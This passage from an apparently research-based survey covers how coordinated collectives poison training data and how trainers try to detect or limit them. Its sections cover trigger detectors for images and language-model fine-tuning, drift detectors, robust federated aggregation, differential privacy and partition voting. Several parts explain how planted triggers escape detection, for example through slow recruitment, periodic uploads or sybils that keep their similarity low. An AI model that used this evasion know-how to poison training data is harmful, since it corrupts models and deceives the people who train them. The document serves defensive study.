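This worked well in all eight versions of the data. The AUROC of the scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.96, and the retrained models correctly labelled 83% to 85% of images with the trigger, almost the same share as for clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points. Here too, when 1.5% of the images carry the trigger and the trainer removes 10%, at least 85% of the removed images are clean.

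In one version, with 5% of the images altered, the method failed at first. Each model was trained on half of the data, which still contained about 1,250 altered images, and it learned the trigger so thoroughly that more examples added nothing. The trigger's strength was close to zero, and even a ranking calculated from the true list of altered images had an AUROC of only 0.61. Training each model on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.99. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had altered. A trainer without that list might conclude that there was no trigger, so a very large collective could escape detection.

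The method's guarantee also fails if a genuine feature with the same number of examples is stronger than the planted one, because the search then finds the genuine examples. For example, if graduates who share a template affect the model more than the protesters do, the trainer removes the graduates. Without any planted examples, the algorithm would still discard 10% of the data, starting with the strongest genuine feature. All eight tests included a planted trigger, so they don't measure how often this would happen.

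Planted features need not be strong either. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, planted seven different triggers in CIFAR-10 and found that models learned some of them faster than clean images and others more slowly. With all seven present at once, the existing defences they tested failed. Spectral signatures did best on this data set, but three triggers still worked almost every time. Some defences look for one label that seems abnormal compared with the others, and these fail when attackers have targeted most of the labels. A platform with several active collectives might pose the same problem.

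Their alternative, BaDLoss, starts with 250 examples known to be clean. It records how the loss on every example changes over 30 rounds of training, and discards the 40% whose curves differ most from those of the clean ones. The seven triggers then succeeded only 8% of the time on average, compared with 64% under the other defences. But only about 8% of the data was altered, so at least four fifths of the discarded images were clean. BaDLoss builds on a technique for finding mislabelled examples by their loss curves. It detects unusual curves, which both planted data and many honest mistakes produce.

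### Screening text for language models

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran the tests most relevant to a company that collects text from the public. They mixed 100 planted question-and-answer pairs with 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics data set. Three anomaly detectors for text each examined the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together, for a total of nine tests. In a tenth test, a language model judged the quality of each pair, including its relevance and safety.

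Five of the ten tests found no planted items. The best result, a recall of 39% and a precision of 37%, came from applying the CVDD detector to the answers alone. The same detector found no planted items when applied to the questions. The language-model judge had a recall of 4% and a precision of 1.7%, slightly worse than the 1.9% precision expected from picking pairs at random. The planted pairs were relevant and well written, so judging quality gave little basis for flagging them. The anomaly detectors had an advantage because the researchers set them to flag 2% of the data, roughly the true planted share, which a real trainer would have to guess.

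Conspicuous alterations are much easier to find than subtle ones. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a language-model judge caught every example that contained an odd inserted word but less than 6% of subtly altered examples. It also wrongly flagged 7.8% of a clean data set.

Zhao and colleagues report far better results for their own detector, GradSentry. It calculates how training on each example alone would change the model's last layer, then measures how evenly that change spreads over different directions. The change from a planted example should spread more evenly, because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response from it. When 10% of examples were altered, GradSentry found all of them in all 16 combinations of data set and trigger. About 95% or more of its flags were correct on three of the four data sets, and a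 little over half were correct on the fourth.

Every planted answer in these tests told the user to click on a malicious link. The detector looks for unusual changes to the model's output, so it may miss a collective that wants a nurse labelled as a developer, which is an ordinary output. Zhao and colleagues tried to disguise the planted examples, and this did not reduce the detector's recall, but they acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who directly minimises the detector's score.

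Zhao and colleagues also ran the filters on data with nothing planted in it, which few others do. GradSentry wrongly removed 2.8% of the examples on average, and 11% on its worst data set. Two rival filters that sort examples into clusters, GraCeFul and CUBE, removed 21% and 27% on average. On one data set, GraCeFul removed almost half of the examples. They suggest that such filters may split the data into a normal and an abnormal group even when there is only one group.

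In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested filters on the output of a real campaign, Poison Fountain. The service generates text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners who object to AI training can pass on to the programs that collect data for AI companies. The researchers collected 2,000 of its responses and checked 322 by hand. About two thirds of those contained false facts, misused software functions or broken logic.

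They then ran the material through public curation pipelines, which developers use to clean training data. A pipeline for code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Three pipelines for text kept between 0.1% and 51% of its text, but they did not detect the errors. Most of the removals came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, which technical writing often breaks. The FineWeb pipeline kept 13% of the planted text, which imitates technical documentation, but only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation.

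These pipelines check quality and were not designed to detect campaigns. But six language models asked specifically to look for the errors didn't do well either. Their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The human reviewers agreed with each other at 0.92.

### When planted examples are rare

Most of these tests plant between 1% and 10% of the data. A real collective may supply far less, and a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple behaviour in a language model. Suppose a detector finds 99% of planted items and wrongly flags only 1% of clean ones. This is how it would do on a million items:

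| Planted items | Planted items flagged | Clean items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 20,000 | 19,800 | 9,800 | 67% |
| 250 | about 248 | about 9,998 | 2.4% |

The false positive rate would have to be about 0.025%, or one clean item in 4,000, for half of the flags in the last row to be correct.

Published detectors fall far short of this. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that combine images and text, found an average of 98.4% of the planted items across 19 data sets, while three rival filters averaged between 7% and 47%. Its average false positive rate was 5.4%. At those rates, if 250 items in a million were planted, it would flag 246 of them and about 54,000 clean items, so about one flag in 220 would be correct.

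A second detector would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would reduce the flagged items in the last row to about 245 planted items and 100 clean ones, a precision of 71%. But a clean item that one detector wrongly flags is likely to be flagged by the next. A résumé from an unusual template has a strange layout, lies far from other items in the model's representation and has few others like it, so three detectors might all flag it because of its template.

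Many evaluations don't give enough information to do this calculation. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveys 21 tests of defences against a related problem, documents planted among those a language model looks up when it answers a question. Twelve report no false positive rate at the threshold the defence uses. AUROC is no substitute, because it measures only how well a detector ranks items, and a trainer also has to choose a threshold. In one experiment, the researchers padded planted medical documents to the length of clean ones. A detector still had an AUROC of 0.953, but at its old threshold the share of planted documents it missed rose from zero to 98.6%. With the threshold set to allow 5% false positives, it still missed 32%.

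How much low precision matters depends on what the trainer does with the flagged items. Discarding about 10,000 items from a million to remove 248 planted ones loses only 1% of the data, though mostly from unusual contributors. Accusing the sender of a flagged item would be a mistake about 98% of the time. Human review can resolve some of the flags, and Zhang and colleagues' reviewers had little trouble agreeing on which documents contained errors. But reviewers would find no error in a real developer's résumé with a "{" after every 20 words.

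## Tests of detectors that compare periods or contributors

Many trainers know when each example arrived or who sent it, so they can compare this month's data with last month's, or one contributor with the others. Researchers have tested comparisons between periods on data streams, and comparisons between contributors in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Honest data also vary in both settings, so a detector that flags any difference will flag honest contributors too.

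### How drift detectors work

A data stream is a sequence of examples that arrives over time, such as résumés uploaded to a job site. Researchers who study streams use "concept drift" to mean any distribution shift, not only a concept shift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, gradual drift (the old and new patterns coexist for a while) and incremental drift (one pattern changes continuously).

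A drift detector monitors the stream and signals when the model needs replacing. One of the oldest, DDM, tracks the model's error rate. When errors rise past a first threshold, the system starts training a new model on recent examples, and when they rise past a second, the new model replaces the old one. Another detector, ADWIN, splits a window of recent examples into an older and a newer part and signals drift if their averages differ by more than a threshold.

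Neither calculation takes the cause of a change into account. If a model's error rate rises from 10% in March to 15% in April, DDM gives the same signal whether employers have renamed some jobs, an annotation firm has hired careless staff or a collective has started coordinating changes to the data. The usual response is to train a new model on the latest data, which is what the collective wants.

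*Online AutoML* (2026) checked whether alarms from a related detector, EDDM, coincided with the researchers' poisoning of a stream of network data. Only a small share of the alarms did. The paper warns against treating a detected drift as proof of an attack.

### A detector built to ignore injected drift

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) gave an early statement of the problem in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. They distinguish noise, which is benign and has no underlying pattern; valid drift, which occurs naturally; and adversarial drift, in which someone crafts data to make the model adapt to a false change or to stop it adapting to a real one.

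These definitions mostly refer to causes, which the data do not contain. The exception is the claim that noise has no pattern, which is wrong for mistakes with a shared cause, such as when hundreds of people misread the same form.

Korycki and Krawczyk also distinguish two kinds of attack. An attacker can inject single corrupted items, which may look like outliers, or a whole concept, which is a group of similar items with consistent labels. Outlier filters miss such a group because each item is consistent with the others.

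Their detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network with one layer for the features, one for the label and a hidden layer between them. It works as follows:

1. Train the network on small batches of 25 to 100 examples, so that the hidden layer stores a compressed description of the stream.
2. Feed in each new example and use the hidden layer to reconstruct its features and label.
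3. Calculate the reconstruction error, R = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)²). The x̃ and ỹ are the reconstructed values, and yₖ is 1 for the example's label and 0 for every other label.
4. Average R over the batch, then fit a straight line through the averages of recent batches to find the trend.
5. Test whether the previous trend helps to predict the new one. If it doesn't, signal drift.

Two additions are meant to make the detector robust. One limits how much examples with extreme errors can change the network. The other adds a model of noise, with switches that turn off input features that seem corrupted. Both reduce the influence of data that fit the current pattern badly. The first examples of a genuine new trend also fit badly, so the method depends on such trends lasting long enough to be detected.

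Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on six artificial and six real streams of 1 million to 9.6 million examples. For the single-item attack, they gave 5% to 25% of the examples random wrong labels. For the concept attack, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 examples. They measured the accuracy of a classifier that adapted when the detector signaled a change.

Their robustness measure is the relative loss

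RLR = (M₀ − Mₗ)/M₀

where M₀ is the accuracy on the clean stream and Mₗ is the accuracy at attack level l. They average it over the levels. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a loss of 0.25, so lower should be better. But their tables treat higher values as better, so the numbers presumably show the share of accuracy that the classifier kept, which would be 0.75 in this example.

| Attack | New detector, range over 12 streams | Five existing detectors, range over 12 streams |
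|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | 0.69 to 0.95 | 0.40 to 0.87 |
| Inserted groups | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.17 to 0.74 |

The new detector performed best on every stream under both attacks. Without its two additions, limiting extreme examples and the noise model, it was only slightly better than the existing detectors. Limiting extreme examples helped more against wrong labels, and the noise model helped more against inserted groups.

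These results call for caution. The first attack uses random wrong labels, which the paper itself defines as noise, so it tests resistance to noise and involves no coordination. In the concept attack, one existing detector scored 0.17 on the longest stream, which has two possible labels. If that score is the share of accuracy kept, the classifier was right at most 17% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The inserted groups made up at most 0.26% of that stream, and it is hard to see how so few examples could do so much damage.

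The larger gap is that Korycki and Krawczyk measured only the classifier's performance. They did not count how often the detector rejected valid drift as hostile or accepted hostile drift as valid. These counts would show whether it can distinguish the two.

### A collective that grows slowly

To separate valid from hostile drift, Korycki and Krawczyk assume that valid drift becomes more and more present as the stream goes on, while attacks may be periodic and usually make up only a small portion of the data. This is a reasonable description of somebody who injects a burst of fake data now and then. It doesn't fit a campaign that keeps recruiting. Their own formula for incremental drift is

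p = (1 − α)D₀ + αD₁

where D₀ is the old pattern, D₁ is the new one and α rises steadily from 0 to 1. This is the mixture formula that Hardt and colleagues use for a collective, with a share that grows over time. So for as long as a collective recruits at a steady rate, its data look just like valid drift in its early stages.

Suppose a job site receives 1,000 résumés a week, and the number that carry a collective's signal rises by one every week. After a year, 52 of the 1,000 carry it. A detector that compares each week with the one before measures a rise of one résumé, which is far too small to trigger an alarm. A comparison with the first week would reveal the change, but would also flag other slow trends in the job market.

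*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated robots. The detectors always failed to detect drift below a certain intensity. Stronger drift made one fragile robot fall after about 25 steps, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. These robots are only an analogy for training data, but a collective could change a model before a detector had enough examples to detect the change.

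Periodic changes are not a reliable sign of hostility either, and some detectors miss them. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) proves that, even with unlimited data, a detector that compares two adjacent windows of equal length misses exactly those changes that repeat with the length of the window, because every window then contains one full cycle. If a collective uploads its résumés only on Mondays, a comparison of whole weeks will never reveal it. In simulations of such a stream, the smallest p-value was usually between 0.27 and 0.39, far too high to raise an alarm. A detector that compared new data with a continually growing reference window found the change easily.

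Hinder and colleagues also used this blind spot to find a leak in a water supply network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. With one-day windows the detector flagged weekends, while with one-week windows it ignored them and mainly flagged the leak. The periodic changes were harmless and the persistent one was the fault, the reverse of what Korycki and Krawczyk assume. The method worked because the researchers knew the harmless cycle in advance.

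### Attempts to find the cause of a drift

Some researchers have looked for traces that only certain causes leave. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) hides some informative features from the model that makes the predictions and gives them to a second model. If an attacker manipulates only the features the first model uses, the two models will disagree. Their disagreement is a useful alarm, but a natural change that affects only some features can also cause it.

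Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, instead use an experiment to look for performative drift, which is drift caused by the model's own predictions. This happens, for example, when applicants copy wording that got other people interviews. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) counts the contest between a detector and people who adapt to evade it as another example.

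The CheckerBoard method divides the inputs into groups and gives each group a fixed prediction, whether or not it is right. After a set number of examples, it swaps the predictions. If people respond to the model, a type of input should become more common while it receives the favourable prediction and less common again after the swap. Natural drift would not be expected to follow the timing of the swaps.

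In simulations without performative drift, CheckerBoard raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, although the significance level was set at 1%. It was also tested on three real data sets with artificial feedback added. On two of them, it detected the drift almost perfectly except when the feedback was very weak. It failed on the third, a set of credit card transactions in which only 0.17% belonged to the rarer class. ADWIN could also detect performative drift in some conditions, but could not distinguish it from natural drift.

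A drawback of CheckerBoard is that the system must deliberately make wrong decisions about some real people. It also detects whether contributors respond to the model, rather than whether they agreed to act together. It could therefore flag a thousand applicants who adapt separately, and it would miss a collective that follows a fixed rule whatever the model predicts.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) sorts drifts by which part of the data-generating process has changed, such as an outside influence or the mechanism that produces the labels. In simulated streams, drifts with different origins left different patterns, which could help a trainer find where a change entered the data. But origin alone would not distinguish a coordinated campaign from a fashion if both changed how people write résumés, because both changes would enter at the same place.

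A drift detector can even make unusual data more likely to enter the training set. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes systems that retrain on the samples the detector ranks as most drifted.

### Honest clients who stand out

In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and starts the next round. It can match each update to the client that sent it, as in the theory of untrusted batches, but it never receives the training examples.

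A single hostile client can ruin an average by sending a huge update. Robust aggregation rules replace the average with something harder to manipulate. Krum uses the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. Multi-Krum removes a fixed number of the most distant updates and averages the rest. Median rules use a middle value. These rules work well when all honest clients have similar data, because an honest update then lies near the others.

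*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that the rules can fail without any attacker, because real clients hold different data. (In computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything.) Suppose 11 clients hold the number 1 and 10 hold −1. The true average is about 0.05, but Krum and the median rules return 1, ignoring the ten clients that hold −1.

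The researchers then trained a model on handwritten digits from 20 honest clients. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the clients held different digits. The model reached 98.8% accuracy with plain averaging, 89.9% with Krum, 82.6% with a median of whole updates and 80.4% with a median taken separately for each parameter. All four methods reached about 98% or more when every client had a similar mix of data. When the clients held different digits, the models trained with the three robust rules (Krum and the two medians) learned only the two or three most common digits.

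*FLARE* (2025) also warns that robust rules can penalise honest clients with unique or rare data. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy a "robustness tax" and notes that Krum discards a fixed number of clients whether or not any are malicious. Multi-Krum set to remove 20 of 100 clients excludes 20 honest clients in every round without an attack. If 5 of the 100 are attackers and it removes them all, it still excludes 15 of the 95 honest clients, or 16%. Honest clients with unusual data are more likely to be excluded. A hospital with unusual patients, for example, may be among the most distant clients in every round.

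Accuracy figures can hide such exclusions. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tested a method called FedLAW on images from 100 classes. When clients' data differed strongly, its accuracy under one attack fell from 32% with 10% malicious clients to 21% with 40%. When the data differed less, its accuracy stayed around 38% or higher under several attacks, even with 40% malicious clients. These results show that differences between honest clients make robust training harder, but they don't show whose data the method ignored. If a group accounts for 1% of the test examples, a model that fails on the whole group loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. To protect such groups, a trainer would have to count the exclusions separately for typical and atypical honest clients.

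### Clients that are too similar

FoolsGold, a defence by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, starts from the opposite premise. It targets sybils, which are several accounts under one attacker's control. Sybils all push the model towards the same goal, so their updates should be more alike than those of honest clients, who each have their own data. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients that resemble each other:

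1. Add up each client's updates from all rounds so far.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of totals, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Parameters that matter more to the model's predictions count for more.
3. If client A resembles client B, but B resembles some other client even more closely, reduce A's similarity to B. This "pardoning" protects an honest client who happens to look a bit like a sybil.
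4. Give each client a weight of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, and rescale so that the most distinctive client has a weight of 1.
5. Push the weights towards the extremes. At the default setting, anything below about 0.38 becomes 0 and anything above about 0.62 becomes 1.
6. Multiply each update by its client's weight and add the results to the model.

The researchers gave each of ten honest clients the images of one digit. Without a defence, two sybils that labelled 1s as 7s caused the model to classify 96% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold effectively blocked the same attack even with 990 sybils. When the researchers varied how much the clients' data overlapped, the model misclassified fewer than 1% of the targeted images.

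Multi-Krum did badly in these tests because the honest clients differed from each other more than the sybils did, so it removed honest clients. FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, because it detects attackers by their similarity to each other. In one such test, on records of network intrusions, it mistook an honest client for the attacker's accomplice and penalised it. Fung and colleagues found that the two methods together could stop a lone attacker and five sybils at the same time, but they had configured Multi-Krum for exactly one attacker.

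The premise also fails for honest clients with the same speciality. In the main tests, only one honest client held each digit, so this case did not arise. If two honest clients held nothing but 7s, their updates would presumably be very similar, and FoolsGold could reduce both weights to zero. The model would then lose its only examples of a 7. The same could happen to two clinics that treat the same rare disease.

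Attackers can also avoid looking alike. Fung and colleagues describe sybils, or fake accounts, that monitor how similar they are to each other and send a harmful update only when the similarity is low enough. When the similarity limit was very strict, the attacker needed at least ten sybils for each honest client with opposing data. This makes an attack harder for one person with fake accounts, but a popular campaign may already have that many real members.

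### Mixing updates before judging them

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into small buckets, averages each bucket and applies a robust rule to the averages, so it doesn't have to judge individual clients. With the 21 clients who hold 1 or −1 and buckets of two, about half of the buckets average to 0, and the rest split between 1 and −1. The median of these averages is then 0, close to the true average.

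The bucket averages differ less than the original updates, so honest minorities are less likely to stand out. But one hostile client contaminates its whole bucket, so buckets of two can double the share of contaminated inputs. In the digit experiment without attackers, buckets of two raised accuracy from 89.9% to 93.3% with Krum and from 82.6% to 97.3% with the median of whole updates.

The researchers also tested a "mimic" attack, in which 5 of 25 clients copied the updates of one honest client. The server cannot filter out the copies because they are identical to honest updates, but they give one client's data too much influence. Under this attack, bucketing raised Krum's accuracy from 37% to 53% and that of the median of whole updates from 79% to 91%. Plain averaging, which has no defense, reached 93%, so both rules reduced accuracy in this test, even with bucketing.

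### A limit when honest clients differ

No aggregation rule can avoid this problem completely. A client that sends a strange update may be malicious, or it may have valuable data that no other client has. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the resulting error, which more computation does not remove, can be at least of the order δζ². Here δ is the hostile share of clients, and ζ² bounds the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient (the direction and size of the change computed from its data) and the average honest gradient.

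Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a more precise limit. They let the average squared difference be as large as G² + B²‖g‖², where g is the average honest gradient. G describes the disagreement that remains when the model is as good as possible for the honest clients on average, and B describes how quickly disagreement grows away from that point. If f of n clients are hostile, no method can guarantee a useful result unless

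f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and even then the guaranteed error cannot be smaller than

(1/8μ) × G² × f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

where μ measures how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. If B is 0, a method can in principle tolerate any hostile share below one half. If B² is 2, the limit falls to a quarter. With 10 hostile clients out of 100, the last fraction is 0.125 when B is 0 and 1 when B² is 7, an eightfold increase. At a B² of 8, there is no guarantee at all.

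This proof, like Qiao and Valiant's for batches, uses two scenarios that the server cannot distinguish. Suppose ten clients pull the model strongly towards one solution, ten pull it strongly towards another, and the remaining eighty have only a weak preference. Either group of ten could be hostile, and no single model is right in both cases.

Persistent attackers stand out if a single model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, because G is then 0 and honest updates become more alike as training goes on. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks often come close to such a fit. But no model can perfectly fit the data of two honest clients who give different labels to the same input, as annotators with different standards do.

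## Training without sorting the data: experiments on limiting any group's influence

A trainer who cannot tell a collective from an honest minority can instead train so that no small group of examples can change the model much. The trainer then doesn't need to identify suspects or explain why the data changed. Differential privacy and voting among separately trained models both work this way. However, training that favours groups the model serves badly can unintentionally increase a small collective's influence.

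### Noise that hides each example

Companies use differential privacy to keep a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in its training set. Take two training sets, d and d', that differ in one record, and any set S of models that training might produce. A training method M is differentially private if, for every such d, d' and S,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d') ∈ S] + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, although in the success bounds it is the model's error, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. When ε is 1, one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2.7, apart from that allowance. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

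The usual method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training in two ways. At each step, it calculates every example's gradient and clips any longer than a threshold, C, by shrinking it to length C. It then adds random noise, in proportion to C, before updating the model.

The formal guarantee weakens quickly as groups grow. For k records the budget becomes kε, so at an ε of 1, ten people acting together could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^10, or about 22,000, which is so loose a bound that it rules out almost nothing. The guarantee therefore does not stop a collective of 125, but the clipping and noise might still do so in practice.

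Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, studied this with a theorem and experiments. The theorem measures success, S, as minus the distance between the trained model's parameters and the ones the collective wants, so 0 is perfect. With high probability,

S ≥ −(1 − ηB)^T × D − (σC/b) × Γ × Δ

The terms are:

- D is the distance at the start, T the number of training steps and η the size of each step.
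- B is the strength of the collective's pull, which grows with its share, α.
- σ sets the amount of noise, and b is the smallest number of examples used in any step.
- Γ = (1 − (1 − ηB)^T)/B describes how noise accumulates over the steps.
- Δ limits the length of a random noise vector and grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters.

The first loss fades as training goes on, but the second remains, and after many steps Γ approaches 1/B. If the pull is proportional to the share and a company doubles the noise, the collective must double in size to keep the same long-run guarantee.

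This is a best case for the collective, because the theorem assumes that members can see the model at every step and send new data that cancels the gradient from everyone else's. With a share of 0.5%, their average gradient would have to be about 199 times as long as the ordinary average to cancel it, and clipping may make that impossible. So the theorem shows the direction of the effect but not how many résumés a real campaign would need.

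In Solanki and colleagues' experiments, collectives changed their data by fixed rules. They inserted a small dash after every 20 words of a résumé, added a patch or a faint grid to images, or shifted one entry in a table of bank customers. They also changed their labels to a target label. The researchers trained models three times at each of six values of ε from 1 to 15 and looked for the smallest collective that succeeded almost every time. On all four data sets, stronger privacy required a larger collective. The trend was the same for other clipping thresholds.

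The company pays for this protection in accuracy. These are the results with the threshold set at the median gradient length:

| Data set | No privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86% | 61% | 57% | 44% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank customers | 82% | 82% | 82% | 80% |

Much of the loss on photographs had already occurred at an ε of 15, where the formal guarantee is very weak because one record could multiply a probability by 3.3 million. Lowering the clipping threshold raised accuracy on photographs at an ε of 1 from 44% to 57%. The résumé figure may be worse than it looks because it counts each possible job label separately, so a model gets credit for every label it correctly leaves out.

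Solanki and colleagues conclude that companies can't rely on privacy methods to keep out collectives without making their models uncompetitive. The results on photographs support this well, but the results on bank data do not, because the privacy methods barely reduced the model's performance there and still raised the number of people a collective needed.

### Many models and a vote

A trainer can also split the data into k parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' predictions by vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each example to a part with a hash function, a fixed calculation on the example itself. Adding or removing an example then changes only one part, and so at most one vote.

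Suppose 50 models vote on a nurse's résumé, and 34 choose "nurse" while 16 choose "software developer". Each added training example can at worst switch one vote from "nurse" to "software developer", which narrows the gap of 18 by two. Nine additions could produce a tie at 25 votes each, and a tenth could reverse the result. If ties go to "nurse", the answer is guaranteed to stay the same after any nine additions or removals. Altering an existing training résumé counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the guarantee covers any four alterations.

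The guarantee cannot cover more than k/2 changes, even if the vote is unanimous. To withstand 125 altered résumés, which count as 250 changes, the trainer would need at least 500 models. With 25,000 résumés, each model would learn from only 50.

Levine and Feizi measured what such splitting does to accuracy. The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which half of the test images were still both correct and guaranteed to stay so:

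| Data set | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
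| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none |

Voting works very well for digits because they are easy enough to learn from 20 examples. Each of the 3,000 models was right only about half the time, but their combined vote was right 93% of the time. For photographs, nine changes out of 50,000 images is a tiny collective. Using more models made both accuracy and protection worse.

Much less accuracy is lost if the trainer can trust the features and only the labels are in doubt. Every model can then learn from all the images but use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 models, this variant had an accuracy of 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels. It gives no guarantee against a collective that puts "{" into its text, because that changes the features.

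Later work improved the vote without removing the trade-off. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between the two leading labels, which raised the share of answers that were both correct and guaranteed by up to 3 or 4 percentage points over the basic methods. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the best learner needs n clean examples to get a case right, no method can tolerate more than on the order of N/n altered examples in a set of N, so cases that are hard to learn would also be hard to protect. Voting already reaches that order, so much larger gains may be impossible.

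Computing power is less of an obstacle than one might expect. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained networks on 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures, making each network narrower as the number of networks grew. Training 16 of them took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network. Classifying 50,000 pictures took the 16 networks 78 to 119 seconds, depending on how many pictures the computer processed at once, compared with about 14 seconds for the large network.

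These guarantees cover the worst case, so a collective too large for them won't necessarily succeed. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that voting methods assume altered examples are few compared with the whole set. If 125 members' résumés are split at random among 50 parts, about 46 of the 50 models train on at least one of them. But altered résumés still make up only 0.5% of each part on average, or two or three per model. That may be too few to learn from, though the theorem doesn't settle whether it is.

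### When the algorithm favours small groups

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can do badly on a small group without raising the average much. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the error on the worst of a range of possible mixtures of the data. A company might choose it for fairness, so that its model handles nurses' résumés as well as developers'.

Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, show that a small collective can benefit from the same protection. They tested two methods, JTT and LfF, that use a weak model to find difficult examples and then give those examples more weight. For JTT, the collective's effective share is

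α_eff = α × (λe_C + 1 − e_C)/(λe + 1 − e)

where λ is the extra weight, e is the fraction of all examples that the weak model gets wrong, and e_C is that fraction among the collective's examples.

Suppose λ is 20 and the weak model gets 10% of all résumés wrong but 90% of the collective's, because it has not yet learned the signal. A collective with a 0.5% share then has an effective share of 3.1%, as if its 125 members were about 780. Suppose instead that the collective has a 20% share, which is large enough for the weak model to learn the signal and get only 2% of the collective's examples wrong. The effective share then falls to about 9.5%.

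The experiments followed this pattern. On CIFAR-10, members of a collective made an almost invisible change to every second pixel in every second row. Small collectives did better under JTT and LfF than under ordinary training, while larger ones did worse. The effect reversed when the collective's share of the data reached about 10%, or about 20% in a simpler artificial data set. A trainer who uses these methods to help neglected groups therefore gives the most help to small collectives, which are the hardest to notice.

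Another method, CVaR-DRO, repeatedly shifts weight towards the examples the current model gets wrong. When Ben-Dov and colleagues trained it on bird photographs with a collective of 30%, the collective's success swung between almost none and almost complete from one pass through the data to the next, so the result depended on when training stopped. Trainers usually decide when to stop by checking accuracy on a separate set of examples, called a validation set. When the validation set contained none of the collective's data and the researchers stopped at the highest accuracy, the collective had no success. When its data were in both sets, its share of the validation set affected its success far more than its share of the training set.

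A trainer who uses such a method could gain a lot from a small validation set whose origins have been carefully checked. But a genuine group missing from that set would presumably fare as badly as the collective, because the stopping rule doesn't account for how well the model performs on that group.

Even ordinary training tends to learn simple features first and may overlook complicated ones, which a collective can exploit. Ben-Dov and colleagues built artificial data in which a simple feature and a complicated one both predicted the label. The more complicated the second feature was, the more successful a collective was when it planted its signal there, because the model had learned little from that feature that conflicted with the signal. When the simple feature had no connection with the label, planting the signal there worked better. A collective's size is therefore a poor guide to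 its influence unless one also knows the training method.

Ben-Dov and colleagues suggested that later work study differentially private training and the methods that make language models safer, such as learning from human feedback. Solanki and colleagues then studied differentially private training. They still list as an open question whether collectives are most effective in a model's initial training data, in its fine-tuning data or in people's ratings of its answers.

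### What rare genuine cases lose

Clipping and voting limit influence regardless of motive, so honest people with unusual data lose influence too. Suppose a training set contains a single midwife's résumé, and a model trained without it would have a 5% chance of labelling another midwife correctly. Differential privacy with an ε of 1 protects the first midwife's privacy by limiting how much her résumé can change the model, so including it can raise that chance to 13.6% at most.

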